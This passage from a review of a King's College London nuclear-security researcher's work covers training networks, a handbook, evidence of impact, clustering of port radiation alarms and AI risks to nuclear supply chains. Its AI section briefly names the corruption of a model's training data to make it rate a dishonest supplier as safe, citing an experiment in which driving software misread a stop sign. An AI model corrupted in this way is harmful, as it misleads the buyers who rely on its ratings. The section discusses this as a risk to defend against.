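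Hobbs now directs the successor, the Nuclear Security Capacity Building Programme, whose name suggests a wider remit than culture alone. King's College London describes it as a joint effort by government, universities and industry to reduce nuclear security risks worldwide.

He is also a former chair of the International Nuclear Security Education Network, which the IAEA set up with universities and research institutions in 2010. Its members write textbooks, train teachers and encourage universities to offer courses in nuclear security. His profile gives no dates for his term. In undated slides titled *Lessons from Educational Approaches to Nuclear Security*, Moran described King's as a founding member and the current chair. The slides mention a 2014 summit and a new contract with a government department. The department closed in 2016, so King's held the chair at some point between 2014 and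 2016, and Hobbs may well have been the chair then.

The network had just over 100 members in 38 states when Moran wrote. By 2023 it had 204 member institutions in 72 states, according to Shang (2024) in *Lessons learned from INSEN and beyond*. Shang credits King's with pioneering the network's professional development courses, which train people who will go on to teach others. King's held the first in 2011, and each course later ran for two separate weeks with a month between them. Moran reported that participants had since set up university courses in South Africa, Morocco and Egypt. This is a concrete result, but it doesn't show how good those university courses were or how long they lasted.

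At KIASS, Hobbs directed teaching for a broader group of professionals, and the institute has launched a flexible MA in Security Studies for them. Nuclear security is a small field, so a general degree can reach many more professionals than a specialist workshop with 16 places.

Hobbs edited *The Oxford Handbook of Nuclear Security* with Sarah Tzinieris of King's and Sukesh Aghara of the University of Massachusetts Lowell. According to King's College London's announcement, *King's academics publish the definitive book on nuclear security* (2023), the book has 41 chapters by 63 authors, some of them from industry. Several chapters cover individual countries, including China, India, Nigeria and Russia. Others cover cyber threats, new reactor designs and nuclear forensics, which traces where seized material came from. The editors also wanted to draw attention to neglected subjects such as military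 nuclear materials.

Hobbs and Tom Parkhouse wrote the chapter on Britain's move from prescriptive to outcome-focused regulation. A prescriptive regulator might specify the height of a fence, whereas an outcome-focused one sets the required result and the operator has to show that its own arrangements will achieve it. Outcome-focused regulation leaves more to operators' judgement, so their managers' attitudes matter more.

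King's called the handbook the first major academic publication on the subject. More than 20 of its authors, about a third, had links to King's. The book shows that Hobbs could bring much of the field together, but it is not independent proof of how the rest of the field regards his work.

### Has nuclear security improved as a result?

The fullest account of Hobbs's influence comes from King's College London's own submission to the 2021 assessment of university research. King's argued there that his group had strengthened nuclear security around the world. The university had good reason to present its work favourably, because the assessment helps decide how much public research funding universities receive.

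King's listed ten items of supporting evidence, and six were letters or emails. All six came from organisations that had a connection with the work:

| Who wrote | Connection with the work | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Decommissioning Authority | Funded the culture study | It would use the interview method in future assessments |
| Energy department, 2019 | Funded the culture programme | Over thirty activities, after which many organisations strengthened their policies and practices |
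| Energy department, 2016 | Part of the government that funded research on detecting smuggled material at ports | The research would help to improve fragmented security at ports |
| Nigerian Nuclear Regulatory Authority | Received training | The training had improved its regulatory practices |
| IAEA | Funded a study of radiation alarms | The study would inform future work |
| Atomic Weapons Establishment | Partner in the verification study | It now considered human factors at every stage of disarmament |

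These people were well placed to know whether the research had changed their plans, but an official who has paid for a project is unlikely to write that it achieved nothing. Keir Allen, who wrote for the Atomic Weapons Establishment, also co-wrote the 2016 paper on the verification study.

The decommissioning authority's letter is probably the strongest evidence. In it, the authority reports a specific decision it made because the interviews offered "greater rationale behind why employees may act in the manner they do". The letter is good evidence that Hobbs and Moran changed how the authority assesses security culture, though it does not show that the culture improved.

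King's also claimed significant effects on policy and practice at the 14 companies that received the restricted report. The text that follows this claim is withheld from the published submission, possibly for good security reasons, which leaves the public without details of what any company changed.

The energy department wrote in December 2019 that the culture programme had engaged practitioners in over twenty countries. Two months later, King's College London reported more than 30 activities in 10 countries. Both could be correct if people travelled from other countries to take part. The figures measure how much the programme did, not whether it made sites more secure.

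Some of the evidence can be checked. King's traced recommendations from the research on ports to a British and American guide presented at the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. It also said that the verification study had informed a disarmament partnership of more than 25 countries. These examples suggest that the research influenced guidance and discussion, but they don't show that it changed what guards and inspectors do.

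Thefts are so rare that most sites would record none before or after a training programme, so counting them would not show whether the training worked. It would be better to assess the same sites before and after, using the same method, and compare them with similar sites that had not yet taken part. The assessors should be independent of King's and of whoever paid for the programme.

They could also test behaviour directly. Someone without a pass might walk through a restricted area while an observer counts how many employees challenge the stranger. A manager could report a practice item missing and time the response. Staff reports of suspicious behaviour are harder to interpret, since an increase might mean there is more to report or that people have become more willing to report it.

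Britain already has part of what such a study would need. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, whose judgements are independent of King's, assess whether operators have effective processes for maintaining a robust security culture. Repeated assessments could show whether those processes had improved, but the study would still need to test behaviour. An operator could publish average results for a group of sites without revealing any one site's weaknesses. The decommissioning authority had 14 companies to work with in 2018, and could have made the comparison by giving half of them the report a year before the others.

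## What has he found about AI and data tools in nuclear security?

Since 2018 Hobbs has studied whether software can help intelligence analysts, customs officers, and the staff who buy parts for nuclear plants, all of whom have more information than they can check. He and his co-authors generally want software to do more of the sorting while people stay involved in the decisions. They tested one method on real data, but most of their other work on the subject is conceptual or relies on examples from other industries.

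### Software for open-source analysts

The first of these papers, *Fusing algorithms and analysts* (2018), followed from the 2014 volume on open-source intelligence. Eldridge, Hobbs and Moran accepted that analysts needed software to gather, filter and link the large amount of public information. They objected to replacing analysts at every stage, from collecting material to interpreting it, because they thought this would limit what open-source intelligence could achieve. They wanted designers to build systems in which analysts and software do what they are good at and make up for each other's weaknesses.

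Suppose an analyst wants to know why a factory is importing unusually strong steel. Software can search a hundred thousand trade records and find every order the factory placed, most of which the analyst would miss without it. But the software might report an innocent factory as a weapons plant, whereas someone who knows the industry may notice that the same steel would suit an ordinary pump maker.

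Eldridge, Hobbs and Moran drew on cognitive engineering, the study of how people and machines can share mental work. Their paper is conceptual, so it provides no evidence that analysts and software together outperform either alone. Language models can now summarise and interpret documents, not just find them, so the best division of labour has probably changed since 2018. Designers can still divide tasks according to the strengths of people and machines, but it is less obvious which tasks should stay with people.

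### Radiation alarms at ports

Customs officers have a similar problem with radiation portal monitors, fixed detectors that scan vehicles and containers for radioactive material. As a lorry carries a container slowly through, the monitor measures gamma radiation and, at many ports, neutrons. Neutrons always set off an alarm, but neutron alarms are rare. Gamma radiation sets off an alarm only above a threshold, because many harmless goods emit small amounts of it, including granite, fertiliser, ceramics, bananas and cat litter.

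When the alarm sounds, an officer compares the reading with the container's declared contents. A sharp spike in the middle of a load of tiles, for example, might mean someone has hidden a radioactive source there. If the officer is still unsure, a colleague can scan the container with a handheld device, which takes about twenty minutes. Unpacking the container can take several people many hours.

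A lower threshold catches more smuggled material but also stops more fertiliser. Highly enriched uranium, the most worrying material, is hard to catch at any threshold because it emits little radiation and a smuggler can shield it.

In *Combating nuclear smuggling*, Downes, Hobbs and Salisbury (2019) studied how ports handle this trade-off. In September and October 2015 they sent an online survey to an international network of people who work on border monitoring, and received 36 responses. They also interviewed regulators, academics, and representatives of shipping companies and international organisations.

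Practice varied so much that they called the global system fragmented. Of the 13 people who answered a question about coverage, six said their ports scanned more than 80 per cent of imported cargo and four said less than 20 per cent. Three of 21 respondents reported that more than 90 per cent of alarms led to a second inspection, while four reported that fewer than 1 per cent did. Most of the ports with low coverage were small, and a smuggler could choose to ship through one of them.

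Much of the equipment was bought because of fears of nuclear terrorism, but five of 24 respondents said their systems were only for health and safety. This is a reasonable aim, since radioactive sources have got into furnaces and contaminated steel in hundreds of recorded cases. But a port that sets a high alarm threshold can detect strong sources like these and still miss enriched uranium.

Commerce also affected the settings, because ports compete on speed and every container they hold has a commercial cost. Twelve of 25 respondents said they chose a threshold mainly to meet a target alarm rate, and eight based it on the material they wanted to find.

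The survey had 36 volunteers, some of whom skipped questions, so it cannot show what share of the world's ports behave in each way. It is good enough to illustrate the variation, which is what Downes, Hobbs and Salisbury said they wanted to do. It gives weaker support to another finding they considered significant, that six respondents said their systems had detected special nuclear material, a category that includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Other studies had cast doubt on whether existing monitors could do this, but the researchers could not learn how much material the ports had found, or how they had detected it.

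### Sorting alarms by their shape

In a later study, *Data Science in Support of Radiation Detection for Border Monitoring* (2020), Hobbs, McBurney and Oliver tested whether software could use readings that ports already collect to work out what had caused an alarm. McBurney and Oliver were in the informatics department at King's. The IAEA funded the work and supplied more than 1,000 alarm records from ports in three countries. The researchers kept 720 after removing those with missing product codes, unreliable weights or obviously faulty readings. Some of the faulty readings probably came from lorries stuck in traffic inside the monitor.

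A monitor takes a reading every fifth of a second, so each container produces a curve of radiation over time. Identical loads can produce curves of very different lengths because some containers went through in about 5 seconds and others took 34. To compare the curves, the researchers used dynamic time warping, a method that engineers have long used to recognise words spoken at different speeds.

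The program takes two curves and calculates the gap between every reading in one and every reading in the other. It then pairs up the readings, starting with the first of each curve and finishing with the last, without going back in time or making long jumps. There are many ways to do this, and the program chooses the one with the smallest total gap. In simplified form:

distance between curves = total gap along the best pairing ÷ number of pairs

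For example, a fast lorry might produce the readings 1, 5, 1, while a lorry carrying the same load at half the speed would produce 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1. Comparing the two series moment by moment would suggest different loads. Dynamic time warping pairs each reading in the short series with two in the long one, so the distance between the series is zero.

The researchers first tried this on five alarms, after adjusting for background radiation and the weight of the cargo. Three containers held fertiliser, one held ceramics and one held clay. The distances between the fertiliser loads were 0.32, 0.53 and 0.55, while the distances from them to the other two loads ranged from 1.23 to 1.50.

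They then grouped larger sets of alarms by similarity. The program starts with every alarm in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. This produces a tree with similar alarms on neighbouring branches. The program doesn't need to be given the number of cargo types in advance, which is useful because a port doesn't know it. In the busiest lane, with 153 alarms, glazed ceramics, bathroom ceramics and fertiliser each tended to cluster together under all three rules the researchers tried for measuring the distance between groups.

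At a port, the program would compare each new alarm with a database of past ones. If a container declared as bathroom ceramics produced a curve like fertiliser's, officers would inspect it. If the curve matched the declaration, an officer would decide whether the match was strong enough to release the container.

The potential saving is large. Hobbs and colleagues estimated that Shanghai, the world's busiest port, would have about 1,800 harmless alarms a day if it scanned every container. But they counted each 20-foot unit of cargo as a container, and a 40-foot container counts as two units, so the real number would be lower.

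They called the work a proof of concept. They judged the clusters by looking at the trees and gave no accuracy figure, so the work doesn't show how often the program would identify a new container correctly. They compared alarms only within a single lane, because weather, background radiation and detector position affect the readings. The product codes came from shipping documents, which a smuggler would falsify. For a working system, they wanted hundreds or thousands of examples of each common product, ideally with the contents confirmed by inspection.

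They also did not test any nuclear material. A small amount of shielded uranium inside a load of fertiliser might barely change the curve, so a program that recognised the fertiliser could help the smuggler by clearing the container faster. The researchers suggested studying how different quantities of nuclear material would affect the clusters. The method is a promising way to save officers' time, but it has not yet been shown to catch smugglers.

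They hoped that ports would use the time saved to lower their thresholds. But in the earlier survey, nearly half of those who answered set their thresholds mainly to meet a target alarm rate, and ports like these might use the time to move cargo faster instead.

### Counterfeit parts

Hobbs's more recent work is about nuclear sites buying what the industry calls counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items (CFSIs). A counterfeit item imitates a genuine product without permission. A fraudulent item is deliberately misrepresented, for instance with a false certificate. A suspect item may not be genuine or may not meet the required standard.

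In 2006 counterfeit steel pipes burst at a nuclear facility in China while carrying steam, and two workers died. The seller probably wanted money and didn't mean to hurt anyone, which would make this a failure of safety. But a saboteur could also supply counterfeit parts. In September 2024 pagers and walkie-talkies exploded across Lebanon and killed more than 30 people, reportedly after Israeli agents hid explosives in devices sold to Hezbollah under a legitimate brand.

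For *Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2024), Hobbs, Zoha Naser (a research assistant at King's), Salisbury and Sarah Tzinieris spent nine months searching news reports, court papers, government archives and other public sources for cases from the nuclear industry and from transport, aerospace and defence. Weak organisational culture, poor purchasing methods and limited training had helped counterfeits enter supply chains, which resembles what Hobbs and Moran found about security at British sites. Most of the public cases concerned safety, so the team had to infer what a malicious supplier might have done.

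The casebook was part of an IAEA project with researchers from 11 countries. According to the IAEA's *Tackling Counterfeit Items in the Nuclear Supply Chain*, confidentiality, fear of lawsuits and national security rules discourage countries from sharing information about counterfeits. The public cases are therefore probably a small and unrepresentative sample.

There are only rough estimates of how common the problem is. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office reported that more than 60 per cent of operating American nuclear plants had, or suspected they had, counterfeit or non-conforming parts. This category is broad, since a genuine part can fail to meet a specification. In *Workshop on Counterfeit, Fraudulent and Suspect Items (CFSI) Management*, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also refers to recent cases in many countries, including counterfeit equipment that suppliers had already delivered.

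In September 2024, Hobbs and Naser surveyed people in the nuclear industry, and over 40 per cent said their organisations had experienced attempted infiltration by counterfeits. They do not report how many people answered. With 20 respondents, the margin of error would give a range of roughly 20 to 60 per cent, while with 400 it would be about five points either way. People who had dealt with counterfeits may also have been more likely to reply. World Nuclear News' *IAEA project considers implications of counterfeit and fraudulent items* describes an anonymous King's survey on the subject that closed on 30 April, but it is unclear if this was the same one. The figure suggests that attempts are not rare, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are across the industry.

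### AI in the nuclear supply chain

The survey result appears in *Counterfeiting, Artificial Intelligence, and Supply Chains in the Nuclear Sector* (Hobbs and Naser, 2025), Hobbs's most direct work on AI. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned it as a background paper for a workshop of 23 experts in January 2025 (VCDNP, *Nexus of Nuclear Security, Artificial Intelligence, and the Supply Chain*, 2025). The paper is about supply chains, and Hobbs and Naser take no position in it on wider risks from AI.

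Hobbs and Naser see two main ways for AI to help against counterfeits, one of which is mapping suppliers. A nuclear operator knows which company sold it a pump, but may not know who made the pump's seals or supplied the rubber. In a 2021 McKinsey survey, only 2 per cent of companies could trace their supply chains beyond their suppliers' suppliers. The American company Altana uses AI to build supplier maps from customs declarations, shipping records and other data. These maps can reveal a high-risk supplier several steps away.

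AI can also inspect the parts. The Israeli company Cybord photographs electronic components during assembly and compares them with large collections of genuine and counterfeit ones. Its software checks the manufacturer's markings and looks for corrosion or cracks that suggest an old or poor-quality component.

Hobbs and Naser describe what these products do but don't give figures for how many counterfeits the products catch or how many genuine parts they reject. The second figure matters because counterfeits are probably a small share of deliveries. Suppose a plant receives 10,000 components, ten of them counterfeit, and its software catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones. Staff would have to investigate about 109 components, about 100 of them genuine.

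The nuclear industry had made little use of AI for managing supply chains when Hobbs and Naser wrote. Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) write in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, the main report of the same project, that the industry had adopted AI for some other purposes.

Most of the paper is about what could go wrong. Someone who corrupts the data used to train a model could make it rate a dishonest supplier as safe, and an insider who knows the model well would have the best chance of doing this. Employees might give a chatbot sensitive information, such as the route of a nuclear shipment or a list of parts the site is struggling to find. Criminals could use AI to make an invented company look real or to forge a certificate. The evidence for these risks varies:

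| Risk | Closest real example in the paper | Did it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Researchers made driving software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign | Yes, in an experiment |
| Leaked information | Samsung employees put source code and meeting documents into ChatGPT | Yes |
| Counterfeit software inside AI systems | Attackers spread fake programming packages that stole users' data | No known attack on an AI system |
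| Fake companies | Firms used AI-generated pictures of invented employees | Yes, outside the nuclear industry |
| Forged certificates | Companies falsified quality records in South Korea, France and Britain | No |

Hobbs and Naser argue by analogy that nuclear sites should expect more forged certificates, because false documents have fooled sites before and AI makes convincing ones easier to produce. They say that none of the past cases involved AI. The publisher's announcement, VCDNP's *Expert Papers* (2025), misleadingly describes the paper's case studies of counterfeits and false certificates as "all enhanced with the help of AI".

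The analogy is reasonable but incomplete. The false records in Britain and France came from inside real nuclear suppliers, which already had the right forms and technical knowledge, so AI would have added little. AI would help an outsider more, because an outsider might not know what a proper test report looks like. However convincing the document looks, buyers can guard against both kinds of forgery by testing the part, and can catch an outsider's forgery by asking the named laboratory whether it issued the certificate.

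Hobbs and Naser overstate the risk when they write in the paper that data stored by chatbots becomes "publicly accessible" as training data. Developers do not normally publish what users type, though a model trained on it may sometimes reproduce parts of it. The risk also depends on the service, since some contracts rule out training on a customer's data.

They also describe AI as "constantly learning". Most models stop learning once training ends and change only when the developer updates them. The European Union's legal definition, which Case Lackner and Zarka quote, says only that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A nuclear site can test a fixed model before first using it and again after every update, whereas tests of a model that changed with every delivery would quickly go out of date. The site would still need to monitor a fixed model's results, because counterfeiters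 will change their methods and the supplier records it uses may be wrong.

### Keeping a human in the loop

Many AI models cannot reliably explain their decisions, but nuclear companies must justify their safety and security judgements with evidence. Hobbs and Naser therefore recommend keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person reviews or can change a system's decision before it takes effect. They prefer this to having someone only supervise the system from a distance. People would check the AI's recommendations about critical parts and new suppliers, and further check test results and certificates. Hobbs and Naser would introduce AI gradually, partly because staff who stop inspecting parts themselves may lose the ability to spot fakes.

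They concede that a site loses much of the benefit of using the system if it cannot do anything without a person's approval. If people trust the system too much, they become complacent and stop noticing its mistakes. Someone who has approved 500 sensible recommendations in a row may not look closely at the next one, much as the guards at Y-12 had grown used to false alarms.

A site could reduce the cost by reserving human review for its most important purchases, such as a reactor coolant pump, and letting software check the rest, such as bolts. But it would have to know which parts are important, and the 2024 casebook warns that any counterfeit could cause trouble in a nuclear facility, "no matter how seemingly small or insignificant".
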